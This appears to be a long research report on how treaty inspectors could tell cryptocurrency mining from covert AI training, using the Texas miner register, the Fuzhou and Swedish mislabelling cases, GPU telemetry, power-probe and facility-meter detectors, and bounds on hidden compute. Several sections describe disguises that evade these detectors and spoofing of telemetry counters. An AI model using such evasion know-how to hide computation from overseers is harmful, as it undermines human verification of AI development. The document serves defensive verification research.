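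An inspector with access to an internet provider's records could in principle have used the first of these weaknesses to estimate a mine's hashrate without the owner's help. Stratum V2 removes this weakness by requiring encryption for connections to a pool outside the site. Its designers call the leak of information about shares unacceptable because it lets outsiders estimate a miner's hashrate, which is what an inspector would want to do. As miners adopt Stratum V2, outsiders will depend more on cooperation from the miner or the pool.

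A company like Riot would lose little privacy, because it has published monthly averages of its hashrate. Hourly logs would reveal more, such as how many machines are broken and the power price at which the company stops mining. Private miners publish much less, so they would lose more privacy.

Sampling limits the data that leaves the site. The operator could keep the complete log on its own computers and give the inspector only the total, the commitment and a few hundred shares. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for power meters, again based on IAEA practice, in which inspectors read the meters on site, accompanied by the owner's staff. They add that countries may find it easier to trust a third party than a rival government. Miners, too, would probably worry less about an international inspectorate than about a competitor or a tax office.

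### The register in Texas

Texas already requires large miners to report to the state. The Public Utility Commission of Texas's *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114* implements Senate Bill 1929. Each year, miners on the state's main grid must give the commission the location, owners, form of business and electricity demand of each site the rule covers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that they must also forecast their peak load.

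The commission wanted the information to help the grid operator keep the power on, not to test whether registered sites are really mining. Its summary of the rule does not mention hashrate, machines, pools or payout addresses. An operator with a hall full of AI chips could register as a miner and report its power demand truthfully. Registration might even make its claim to be mining more believable to someone who didn't know how little information the state had requested.

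The rule also leaves out many sites that would matter under a treaty. According to The National Law Review's *Texas PUC Finalizes Registration Rule for Large Miners of Bitcoin* (2025), it covers only sites that take more than 75 MW of retail electricity and can interrupt at least 10% of their peak demand. A site just below 75 MW could run about 57,000 H100-class chips, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. Power from a site's own generators may not count towards the threshold, since it is set in retail electricity. A large mine that never switches off could also be missing from the register for a legitimate reason, because the rule covers only sites that can interrupt their load.

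Miners who fail to register risk a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation per day, Utility Dive reports. The imaginary 100 MW mine earns about $184,000 a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation would take roughly a seventh of its revenue. That should be enough to make an honest miner register. It would be a minor expense for a company hiding a training run, which could also avoid the penalty by registering as a mine.

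Even these limited questions worried miners, who told the commission that their answers would include commercially sensitive information. Riot and an industry association had already sued to stop the federal survey. Miners would presumably resist a rule requiring share logs even more, although the logs would cost them very little to produce.

A government could put the duty on pools instead. Luu and colleagues found that fewer than ten pools had nearly 95% of Bitcoin's mining power at the time, so a few reports could cover most of the network. But a government can compel only the pools in its jurisdiction, and a miner can move to a foreign one.

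Texas has data on mines' locations and electrical loads but not on their output. Mining pools have the output data but lack reliable locations for the machines. A state that could get both datasets could look up a registered 100 MW mine and ask which pool account shows the 5 EH/s expected from it.

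## Fuzhou and Sweden: mining declared as other computing

The Texas register depends on operators to describe their own business truthfully. In Fuzhou, a city in China's Jiangxi province, and in northern Sweden, operators ran cryptocurrency mines and declared them as some other kind of computing. A treaty inspector would worry about AI training declared as mining, but would rely on much the same records to detect it.

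### The "supercomputing" centre in Fuzhou

Xiao Yi became Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, the city's most powerful post, in 2015. The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021) reports that he went to Germany with a businessman, Lin Qingxing, to sign a deal with Genesis Mining, then one of the largest Bitcoin miners. The partners planned to spend more than $1.6 billion on "supercomputing" data centres with room for half a million servers. Genesis would supply the machines, Lin's company Chuangshiji would build and run the data centres, and the city would provide land and political support. The city government did not say that the servers would mine cryptocurrency.

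Xiao knew about the mining. *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft documentary* (Yang, 2023) quotes Lin as saying that he had told Xiao about it, and that Fuzhou needed a showpiece for its digital economy. Xiao promoted the company as a "big data" and "cloud computing" business. In 2018 the central government asked local governments to help miners leave the industry and banned new mining projects under any label. Xiao then had city departments make up statistics and reclassify the company's electricity use. *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession* (Shen, 2023) reports that he also told the company to "put up a performance" when other officials inspected it.

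Yang and Shen both draw on a documentary that state television made with the party's anti-corruption agency. According to the documentary, the company ran 160,000 machines and used about 10% of Fuzhou's electricity from 2017 to 2020. Those figures are part of the state's case against Xiao, who confessed on television before the court reached a verdict, so they need some independent support.

In a lawsuit, Genesis demanded the return of 560,000 GPUs and 60,580 Antminer S9s, according to The Block's *China Supreme Court sides with Genesis Mining*. At six GPUs to a rig, which McDonald found was typical, the rigs and S9s add up to about 154,000 machines, close to the documentary's 160,000. The S9s would have drawn about 83 MW. Each GPU could compute about 29 million Ethereum hashes a second, so at the average efficiency McDonald measured, the GPUs would have drawn another 42 MW, and probably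 more because they were an old model. The total of 125 MW comes to 1.1 TWh a year. If that was a tenth of Fuzhou's consumption, the whole city used about 11 TWh.

So the size of the mine is credible. The claim that Xiao had statistics invented still rests on the official account.

### How the mine came to light

Genesis, which owned the machines, exposed the mine in court because it had stopped getting paid. In September 2018 Chuangshiji suspended payouts to Genesis, accusing it of not paying its electricity bills. The Block reports that Chuangshiji then redirected the mining income to its own addresses. Genesis sued in a Fuzhou court in May 2019. People familiar with the case told The Block that it was delayed at first because local officials protected Lin, and Genesis eventually raised the matter through the German embassy.

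Jiangxi's high court ordered the return of 485,681 GPUs in 2020. China's Supreme People's Court upheld that decision on 23 June 2021 and described the site's business as using computers to win virtual currency. The Fuzhou court had received similar information two years earlier, in Genesis's claim for 60,580 Antminer S9s. These machines can only mine, so the claim was hard to reconcile with a cloud-computing centre.

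Anti-corruption investigators opened their case against Xiao in May 2021, about four years after the mining began. The Block suggests that the lawsuit drew senior officials' attention to Lin's business. That is plausible, but the official accounts don't explain what prompted the case, and Xiao had been taking bribes since 2008, so investigators may have discovered the mine while looking into the bribes.

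Xiao pleaded guilty to taking bribes and violating the rules on mining, according to Caixin's *Senior Provincial Official Pleads Guilty to Graft and Flouting Crypto Ban* (2022). On 22 August 2023, a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison. The life term was for bribes of more than 125 million yuan ($17 million), according to Cao's *Former adviser jailed for bribery* (2023), though news reports often connect it with the mine. Xiao received six years for abuse of power, which covered his support for mining companies.

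### Why Swedish miners said they sold computing power

The Swedish operators had a simpler motive, which was to deduct value-added tax (VAT). A Swedish business charges VAT on its sales and deducts the VAT it has paid on its purchases. The Swedish Tax Agency holds that mining is outside this system, because a miner receives new coins from a network and has no identifiable customer. A miner therefore can't deduct the VAT on its machines, but a company that sells computing power to a customer can.

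The VAT deduction is valuable to miners because they buy so much hardware. Hive, the listed miner that moved its GPUs to AI after the Merge, spent $66 million (about SEK 660 million) on equipment in 2021, mostly for its Swedish subsidiary, according to Bodens kommun's *Data Center Makes AI Push in Boden* (2025). At Sweden's standard rate of 25%, VAT on that amount would be about SEK 165 million.

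The Swedish tax agency audited 21 mining companies for the years 2020 to 2023 and reported that 18 of them had given misleading or incomplete information about their business. It charged them about SEK 990 million in extra tax. *Halv miljard in i razzia mot kryptoföretag* (Karlgren, 2026) reports that the next round of audits cost nine companies another SEK 529 million between 2024 and 2026. Some operators had told the agency that they supplied computing power or other taxable services.

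Most of the companies in the second round were in Boden, a northern town with cheap hydropower. IceNews' *Six crypto firms ordered to pay $56M in additional taxes in Sweden* (2026) gives a total of almost SEK 540 million for six companies there, which can't be right if the total for all nine was SEK 529 million. The lower figure is safer to use because it comes from the agency itself and includes a breakdown.

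The companies seem to have risked little. The SEK 529 million consisted of 471 million in VAT and 57 million in penalties, so the penalty was about 12% of the tax. If a dishonest operator expected only to repay the tax plus 12%, a false claim would be worth making unless the chance of getting caught was above 89%. Interest, legal costs and possible prosecution make a false claim less attractive than this calculation implies, but a treaty with penalties on this scale would deter very few people.

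### Appeals and open disputes

Courts have so far sided with the agency. Crowdfund Insider's *Sweden Targets Boden Crypto Miners with Extra Tax Bills* reports that several companies lost in both the administrative court and the court of appeal. Hive's two Swedish subsidiaries were among them. They received their first adverse decisions in December 2022, more than four years after Hive set up in Boden.

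On 20 July 2026 Hive asked for permission to appeal to the Supreme Administrative Court, though its lawyers thought success unlikely, according to The Energy Mag's *Swedish Tax Scrutiny Shadows Crypto Miners’ Pivot to AI*. Hive has set aside SEK 822 million for the disputed tax, penalties and interest. Its main Swedish subsidiary has gone into financial reconstruction because it can't pay.

Unlike Xiao, Hive was open about its cryptocurrency business. It went public as a cryptocurrency company, and Boden's municipal website says it came to town to provide services for producing Bitcoin. Hive argues that it produced hashrate and sold it to customers as a service, citing an advance ruling and an opinion from a VAT professor. Everyone involved knew that the machines were hashing, but they disagreed about whether Hive was mining for itself or working for someone else.

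The dispute over Northern Data, a German company that has moved from mining to AI, is harder to judge. The agency has proposed refusing tax deductions at two of the company's subsidiaries on the grounds that some of their work in Boden was mining. The amount is about SEK 518 million, including possible penalties. Police searched premises in Germany and Sweden in September 2025 and arrested four people on suspicion of VAT fraud. Northern Data denies wrongdoing, and no court has found against it. The company says the authorities misunderstood its older mining business and the tax treatment of its GPU cloud service, and suggests that the agency relied on incomplete operating data.

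The Swedish tax agency can demand contracts and accounts, which most outsiders could not get. Karlgren reports that its investigators still struggled to establish who was using the mining equipment and what kind of business the halls were running, according to its head of intelligence, Patrik Lillqvist. A treaty inspector with only an operator's description and an electricity bill would have a harder job.

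### Who had the records

In both countries, several organisations had evidence of what the machines were doing, but few had a reason to compare it with what the operator had declared.

| Who could have known | Fuzhou | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supplier | Metered roughly a tenth of the city's use, which officials then put in another category | Metered the load, which the tax rules treated like that of any other data centre |
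| Local government | Its leader knew about the mining and promoted the site as cloud computing | Boden's development company was Hive's landlord, and the municipality described the Bitcoin business openly |
| Tax office | Played no known part in exposing the mine | Received claims for VAT deductions and audited them years later |
| Equipment owner or supplier | Genesis knew from the start and listed its machines in court in 2019 | Sellers of ASICs knew that the machines could only mine, but not who would own the coins |

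The Fuzhou mine also had many visitors. Staff said the company sometimes received seven or eight groups in a day, according to The Block. Visitors who knew what a GPU data centre looks like might have noticed the cheap rigs and sparse networking, but most had come to admire the company. Any of the lenders and government agencies that provided it with more than 2.4 billion yuan in loans, guarantees and other support could have asked for a list of its cloud customers.

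Sweden's electricity tax shows that an accurate record can be useless for checking a mining claim. Until July 2023, data centres paid a much lower rate than most businesses. In *HFD 2022 ref. 5* (2022), the Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) considered a company that said it would only mine, at a site of just over 1 MW. The court ruled that mining was a form of information processing, so the site counted as a data centre and qualified for the lower rate.

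A miner therefore had nothing to gain from hiding its business when claiming this relief, and someone reading the records couldn't have told a mine from an email provider. Riksrevisionen, Sweden's national audit office, found that the government had not yet followed up or reconsidered the relief, which was going to fewer and larger companies than forecast.

### What a declared purpose is worth

Operators in both places described their mining as a kind of computing that the rules treated better. Chinese policy discouraged mining and favoured the digital economy, so operators in Fuzhou called a mine a supercomputing centre. Swedish VAT rules favoured sales of computing power, so mining companies said they sold it. If a treaty restricted AI training but not mining, some operators would have a similar reason to call a training site a mine.

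A checker should therefore find out what an operator gains from its description before giving the description any weight. The description is better evidence when it goes against the operator's interest, as it would if a Swedish company admitted to mining and gave up its VAT deductions, or when someone tests it and can impose a serious penalty. Neither condition was met in Fuzhou or Boden for the first few years.

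Even a true description can be too broad to reveal a change of use. Hive is moving its Boden operations from mining to AI. According to The Energy Mag and Evertiq's *HIVE köper datacenter i Boden* (2026), it has been converting a 7 MW site and plans to convert a 32 MW one, which it is taking over as it shuts down its mining there. Hive described its mining business as "computing services", a term that fits AI equally well, so a register that recorded only those words would show no change when GPUs replaced the ASICs.

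### Meter readings and the labels on them

An electricity record includes a meter reading and a label stating how the energy was used. A false reading usually makes the supplier or the customer lose money, while changing the label costs nothing. Xiao's departments changed the label and the published statistics, but the documentary doesn't mention meter tampering. Investigators later calculated the mine's share of the city's electricity, which suggests that accurate readings or bills had survived.

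An inspector should therefore ignore the customer category and ask for substation readings, preferably from a grid company that doesn't answer to the local government. If Fuzhou used 11 TWh a year, its average load was about 1,260 MW. A 125 MW mine, about a tenth of that, would have been obvious to whoever ran the lines into the city, however it was classified in the statistics. A 10 MW AI cluster would have been less than 1% of the total, so a regional check would miss it.

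The danger is greatest when the people who keep the records also want to hide the activity. Xiao controlled the departments that compiled Fuzhou's statistics. A national government hiding its own training run could do the same on a larger scale, and its grid company might cooperate. The evidence that exposed the false descriptions came from Genesis in China and the tax agency in Sweden, which both stood to lose money because of them. It would help an inspector to look for someone in a similar position, such as an unpaid equipment supplier or a neighbouring grid operator that has to balance the same lines.

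### Mining is easier to find than training

The operators in Fuzhou and Sweden were trying to hide mining, which leaves traces outside the building. Mining machines normally have to contact a pool, and someone has to receive the coins. Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) reports that during China's 2021 crackdown on mining, Jiangsu province found about 4,500 internet addresses associated with illegal mining, roughly a fifth of them at public institutions. Those miners were using someone else's electricity, so their own bills would not have exposed them.

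A training run uses no mining pool or public ledger. Its owner can keep the finished model on site and earn nothing from it for months, so there may be no missing payments to prompt a lawsuit like Genesis's.

This makes a false claim to be mining harder to disprove than a false claim to run a cloud service. In Fuzhou, a steady stream of shares going from the halls to a pool would have been enough to show an inspector that the site was mining. A supposed mine that was secretly training a model could send genuine shares too, so the inspector would also have to calculate how much of the site's power use the mining didn't account for.

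## Experiments that tell mining from training by power and telemetry

Mining and training make different demands on a chip, so measuring a site's electricity in more detail than total megawatts, or measuring the chips' own activity, might show which of them is using the site's unexplained power. Researchers ran three experiments along these lines in 2026. All three separated training from other work well, but only one included any mining.

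### From hidden miners to hidden training

Earlier researchers had the opposite aim of finding hidden mining. In cryptojacking, intruders mine on other people's computers. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which Gangwal and colleagues looked for covert mining in performance counters, which count events inside a processor. Gangwal and colleagues predicted that a miner might be able to obscure the pattern in the counters by mining less intensively, but would earn less. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues presented MagTracer, which looks for mining in the magnetic signals that leak from a GPU.

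An inspector at a suspected training site can't trust the computers' instruments the way a cryptojacking victim can, because the victim owns the computer, while an operator who may be hiding something controls the site's machines.

### Nine counters inside the GPU

Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 keeps a set of counters that software can read without slowing the chip down. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: processor load, memory load, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the host computer. None of these counters reveals the program, the data or the model.

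The recordings cover 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data centre chip. Of the runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included 65 runs of scientific computing, 36 of rendering or video processing, 36 of cryptocurrency mining and 34 of idle GPUs.

A program then split the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as averages, variability and signs of regular repetition. It learned to identify training from these statistics using a random forest, in which 400 decision trees voted on each window. The program classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It missed 1.1% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others.

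Changes over time matter because a single measurement can make inference look like training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 ways of running inference and similar work on an H100, and 101 of them did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does. But inference runs data forward through the model once, while training also works backwards through it to calculate corrections, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

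Mining should be easier to tell from training than inference is, because it has no forward or backward pass and, for an Ethereum-type coin, consists mostly of steady memory reads. But Rahman and Tajdari give one error rate for all non-training work, most of it inference, so the 98.2% figure doesn't measure how well the method separates mining from training. Thirty-six mining runs are also few, since mining varies with the coin, the card and the owner's settings.

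Even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If the program misclassified an honest miner's GPU at the average rate of 3.1%, it would flag about 90 of the day's 2,880 half-minute windows as training. A checker should therefore look at the share of the day that the program flags and ignore isolated windows.

An inspector would also need reference recordings from many kinds of GPU. The program was often less than 50% accurate on data centre chips when trained on a single consumer card, but at least 99.8% accurate on a ninth GPU model when trained on the other eight. All nine were Nvidia models released since 2020, so the results don't cover AMD's cards or the older Nvidia cards in many former Ethereum mines. The study also didn't test any machine with more than eight GPUs.

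### Why the counters need protection

An operator who controls the computer also controls the software that reads the counters. That software could return invented numbers, or readings recorded earlier, while the GPU was mining. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the readings would be false.

Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold only with three protections in place. The monitor must read the counters by a route that the operator can't alter. The GPU must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware, and include a fresh number from the verifier so that old readings can't pass as new ones. (An inspector's random number does the same job in a miner's shares.) The computer must also prove when it starts that the monitoring program is genuine.

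Measuring power outside the computer provides a partial check. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the GPU's own for 49 workloads. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 W more than the GPU reported. Under some disguises the gap was 180 to 230 W, because keeping up the disguise put a heavy load on the main processor, which the GPU's counters don't measure.

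Protected counters would be most useful at a site where the operator openly has GPUs and says they are mining. A Bitcoin ASIC has no such counters, and an operator hiding GPUs among ASICs would not volunteer readings from the GPUs.

### A probe on the power cable

An inspector who measures a GPU's electricity supply directly doesn't have to trust the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, which covered training and inference with 17 open models, as well as 25 kinds of non-AI work.

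Their classifier, also a random forest, sorted 97% of the recordings correctly into training, inference and non-AI work, even though its training data included no recordings of the models it was tested on. Always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The most recognisable part of training was the optimiser update, when the chip applies corrections to the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip briefly draws less power and its current varies more slowly.

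The probe could be much simpler than the one in the experiment. Nearly all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second. The classifier was still right about 95% of the time with 38,000 readings a second, slightly fewer than a compact disc uses for sound.

The 25 non-AI workloads included an idle GPU, sorting, copying data, multiplying matrices and generating random numbers, but no mining. The closest to Ethereum-type mining was probably a program that read memory at random locations. A reasonable guess is that the classifier would put mining with the other non-AI work, but a checker would want recordings of real mining software before relying on that.

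All the recordings also came from one GPU, so the method may work less well on others. Someone has to attach the probes, which requires access to the building and probably a continuing presence there. Sampling would keep the number of probes down. If 10,000 of the 70,000 GPUs in a hall were training a model, 20 probes on randomly chosen GPUs would include at least one of the 10,000 about 95% of the time. The operator must not be able to pause the job while the inspector attaches the probes.

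### The rhythm of training at the facility meter

An inspector is more likely to get a meter on the electricity supply to a whole building than a probe on every GPU. Training may be visible at the meter too, because thousands of GPUs work in sync. They all calculate, then exchange results and wait for the slowest GPU before starting again. The building's load rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, about once a second.

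Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter could pick up this rhythm. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated a facility using a model by Ko and Zhu (2025), whose parameters come from published measurements. In this model, a training run repeats its cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. The calculation takes 55 to 80% of each cycle, and the GPUs' power drops by about 30% for the rest.

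An overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow a whole run for minutes or hours, which makes its rhythm harder to find. A test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98% of perfectly regular runs but only 23% of runs whose pace varied by 0.4 cycles a second.

Kimpson and colleagues' detector follows the rhythm of training as it drifts. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the load in each frame varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. On a plot of these measurements by time and frequency, training appears as a bright, wavering line. The detector then looks for the brightest path across the plot, with a penalty for every change of frequency.

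If L is the brightness at each point, measured as the logarithm of its strength relative to the middle value for that frame, and the path moves by d frequency steps in total, the score is:

V = (sum of L along the path − d) / 36

Viterbi tracking, a method from sonar, gives a high score to a steady or slowly drifting line. Random fluctuations may be bright in places, but a path connecting them has to jump around, which lowers its score. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold at about 0.91, the score that 1% of simulated windows without a main training run exceeded. A typical inference trace scored 0.73.

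At that threshold, the detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, however much their pace varied. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Hourly readings can show a miner switching off when power is expensive, but they completely average out the rhythm of training.

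A false-alarm rate of 1% per window would still give an honest site about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive windows. Each window gets a weight of 1/(2√p), where p is the fraction of training-free windows that would score at least as high. The detector multiplies these weights and flags a site only when the product passes 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 has a weight of 5, so five of them in a row are enough, while an ordinary window with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.7 and lowers the product. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, this rule produced three false alarms.

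Kimpson and colleagues were asking whether an operator who declares inference is really training, so all these tests compared training with inference, and none simulated a mine.

Their detector finds a rhythm, which loads other than training can also produce. In a separate test, a set of fuller classifiers was given five simulated loads that train no model, including a power controller that kept switching up and down, a repetitive non-AI program and inference requests that arrived at regular intervals. The classifiers labelled at least 97% of the traces of each load as training. On a real A100, the card's own power management produced a cycle that repeated 0.31 to 0.45 times a second, which is inside the range the detector searches. An inspector who got an alarm would have to rule out such causes, perhaps by recording the site's ordinary rhythms beforehand.

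### What disguises cost

All three teams also tried to hide training from their own detectors. The table gives detection rates for disguises that the two classifiers had not been trained on, and for schedules designed to evade detection by the facility meter.

| Experiment | Most disguises | Hardest disguise | Cost of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 95.2% on average | 43% | Not reported |
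| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% for three of four | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | 28–69% of training speed |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of 46 settings | 27% of windows, but 87% of runs within a day | 93% more computation for the same result |

One family of disguises in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment made AI training look like scientific computing or mining. A classifier that had learned only from ordinary workloads caught 18 to 27% of the training disguised this way. After learning from other disguises, but not from this family, it caught 99.1%. Detection rates for the other disguises that the researchers introduced in the same round were 80 to 100%.

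An inspector could expect similar gains from training a classifier on known disguises, but should keep the classifier secret. Rahman and Tajdari's lowest detection rates, 43 to 87%, were for disguises designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version of their classifier. They detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several GPUs, which is encouraging because a run large enough to matter under a treaty needs thousands of GPUs.

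Disguises that slow training also give inspectors more time. With 60 MW of H100-class chips, a disguise that cut training speed by 28 to 69% would stretch a run of 10^26 operations from about 63 days to between 88 and 205. The 93% figure has a weaker basis, since Kimpson and colleagues measured it by training a model of only 30 million parameters.

Equipment that smooths a site's load could also weaken the rhythm, and an operator might install it to avoid disturbing the grid. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate energy storage large enough to flatten the load completely. They suggest putting a meter between the storage and the chips, where the rhythm would still appear.

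### What a mine's load looks like

A hall of ASICs has no obvious mechanism that would make its power draw pulse once a second. Each machine repeats the same short calculation independently of the others. They all switch to new work when someone finds a block, but that happens about every ten minutes, far below the frequency range the detector searches.

Electrical engineers have measured mining machines mainly to learn how they respond to grid faults. *Electromagnetic Transient Model of Cryptocurrency Mining Loads for Low-Voltage Ride Through Assessment* (Samanta, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) models the power supply of an Antminer S19, a common ASIC, and checks the model against a real one. The supply keeps its power constant, so it draws more current when the voltage falls slightly. The paper also cites earlier measurements at two industrial mines, where the power factor stayed between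 0.994 and 0.995. The power factor measures how closely the current follows the voltage, so these readings suggest smooth running but don't prove that the load was flat from second to second.

A flat load isn't enough to identify a mine. Conventional cloud data centres typically have a constant load too, according to slides by CIGRE USNC (2025), the American branch of an association of grid engineers.

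Not every mine's load is flat, either. *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* (2026) found that miners in Texas mostly keep running when electricity is cheap and reduce their load once the price is high enough, which is consistent with Riot's curtailment. *Physical and Economic Viability of Cryptocurrency Mining for Provision of Frequency Regulation* (2023) argues that mines can also respond fast enough to help keep the grid's frequency steady, a service that requires continual small changes in load. A mine providing this service could have a constantly changing power trace without any GPUs. The grid operator would have a record of its instructions, so an inspector could check whether they explained the changes.

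Sudden changes in power draw are poor evidence too. ESIG's *Large Loads* (2026), a report by a nonprofit group of grid specialists, documents that mines and AI data centres both take their power through electronics that can ramp up or down within seconds. ESIG warns that an AI training cluster can drop hundreds of megawatts instantly. A mine can do the same when the voltage dips. In October 2022, faults in West Texas cut off more than 400 MW of load, including mines.

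How a site recovers from a fault may be more informative, though it is still a weak clue. According to TRC, an engineering consultancy, mines restart in stages, whereas a site with battery backup can restore its load at once. If a supposed mine came through a deep voltage dip without a staged restart, an inspector might ask why it had so much backup equipment. However, Samanta and colleagues expect data centres to respond to such disturbances much as mines do, and an undeclared AI site could go without backup.

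These measurements cover either fractions of a second or whole hours, while training's power cycles fall in between. A rough calculation suggests that these cycles would stand out against a mine's power draw. Suppose a mine uses 85 MW to run 24,000 ASICs at 3.5 kW each, and each machine's power varies at random by 5%, or 175 W. Independent variations partly cancel, so the total variation grows only with the square root of the number of machines, to 175 W × √24,000, or about 27 kW. In the simulated facility, power per GPU, including its share of the overhead, falls by about 23% in every cycle. A 10 MW training cluster with the same pattern would swing by about 2.3 MW, more than 80 times as much as the miners.

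The estimate assumes that each miner's power draw varies independently. A site-wide controller that adjusts thousands of machines together could produce a much larger swing, as could pumps or chillers that switch on and off. A few days of power readings taken twice a second at a working mine would show whether such swings occur, and its operator could collect them cheaply. Metering each row of machines separately would make an inspector's task easier, because a row of GPUs in training would pulse and send no shares.

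### How much computation a power reading can hide

Checking a limit in FLOP requires knowing how much computation a site does as well as what kind. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a companion to the simulated meter paper, examines how much hidden work an operator could do without making a declared workload's energy use look suspicious.

Kimpson and colleagues write a chip's power as P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ covers everything else, such as idle power and cooling. A meter measures only P. If r were fixed, an inspector could calculate F, but the operator can change r. On an A100, they measured values of r from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of this 25-fold range came from the number format, since arithmetic with 8-bit whole numbers takes far less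 energy than arithmetic with 32-bit fractions. The values being multiplied also changed r by almost a factor of two.

The range leaves room for hidden work. Suppose an operator declares C operations, each of which could honestly cost anything from r_low to r_high. The inspector has to accept an energy bill based on r_high. If the operator does the work at r_low, the difference is available for something else. With ΔE₀ as the uncertainty in the overhead energy and r_hidden as the cost of each hidden operation, the most that the energy allows is:

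hidden operations = ((r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE₀) / r_hidden

If the declared work takes up a fraction h of the chip's capacity, only 1 − h is left for the hidden work, although an A100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time.

For declared work in 16-bit arithmetic, the measured values are 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The hidden operations that use the least energy take 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead is uncertain by 41 W. As a share of the chip's full capacity for declared work, the energy limit is about 2.14h + 0.26 and the time limit is 2(1 − h). The energy limit rises with h while the time limit falls, so the worst case is where they meet, at h = 0.42. There, the power reading can't rule out hidden operations numbering 1.16 times what the chip could perform if it spent the whole period on declared work.

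That figure is an upper bound, and a real operator might not be able to set every choice to its most favourable value at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while matching the energy of an honest run. The table shows how further checks lower the bound, with each row adding a condition to those above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of declared capacity |
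|---|---|
| The energy used and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again on trusted chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the AI computations in the tests | 0.071 |
| The chip is active throughout, so its overhead can't be that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The last figure in the table is hard to achieve because running the work again helps only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can yet verify. Without the clock speed, the bound stays at about 1. If the inspector assumes that hidden training would use 16-bit arithmetic, which is likely, the bound falls from 1.16 to 0.66 without any other check. All these figures are for A100s and come from the chip's own energy counter rather than an outside meter.

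The result assumes that someone has confirmed the declared work happened. This is difficult for most computing, but a miner can do it with a log of shares. The log would also make the time limit useful at a GPU mine. If the shares prove that a set of cards spent 95% of the time hashing at full speed, at most 5% is left for training. The limit isn't exact, because training could use arithmetic units that Ethereum-type mining leaves idle, but it would compete with the mining for memory.

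At an ASIC mine, the time limit doesn't apply to hidden computing, which would run on separate GPUs. The inspector can estimate that computing only from the unexplained power, and converting power into operations brings back the uncertainty in r. If 10 MW went entirely to A100s, they could perform between 4.6 × 10^18 and 9.1 × 10^18 16-bit operations a second, depending mostly on the values being multiplied. If the number format were also unknown, the range would be from 5 × 10^17 to 1.3 × 10^19. Newer chips would do more with the same power. An unexplained 10 MW would therefore be a good reason to ask to see the machines, but it wouldn't show on its own that the operator had exceeded a FLOP limit.

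## Currencies mined by AI computation: Pearl and Qubic

An inspector can subtract the power used for a mine's proven hashing from its total power use because the hashing has no other purpose. This does not work if the mining itself consists of AI arithmetic, since the same power could also have trained a model. The developers of two currencies, Pearl and Qubic, say their currencies are mined this way.

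In proof of useful work, the heavy computation that secures a currency also produces a result that someone wants for its own sake. The idea is older than Bitcoin. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) traces it to 1992, when Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed deterring spam by making email senders do a demanding calculation, and hoped that the calculation might one day serve a second purpose. As late as 2019, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thought a workable scheme was "probably not feasible".

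Basing a currency on useful work is difficult because the work has to start from the miner's own problem, and the miner can choose an easy one.

### Turning a multiplication into a proof

Komargodski and colleagues solve this for the multiplication of two matrices, A and B. They estimate that such multiplications make up at least half of the computation in training a neural network, and often 70 to 80%.

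The miner first hashes A and B together with a fresh number from the network, and uses the result to generate two matrices of random noise, E and F. It then multiplies A + E by B + F. Miners can't do this calculation in advance, because the noise depends on the fresh number. Choosing matrices full of zeros gives no advantage either, because the miner still has to multiply the noise.

To get the useful answer, the miner has to take the noise out again:

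AB = (A + E)(B + F) − AF − E(B + F)

With fully random noise, each of the two corrections would take as much work as the original multiplication, so an honest miner would do three times the work of one who only wanted the reward. The scheme therefore builds each n × n noise matrix from two thin matrices, each r numbers wide. Multiplying by a thin matrix takes about r/n of the work of a full multiplication. Adding and removing the noise takes seven of these thin multiplications, so with n = 8,192 and r = 64 the extra arithmetic is about 5.5%.

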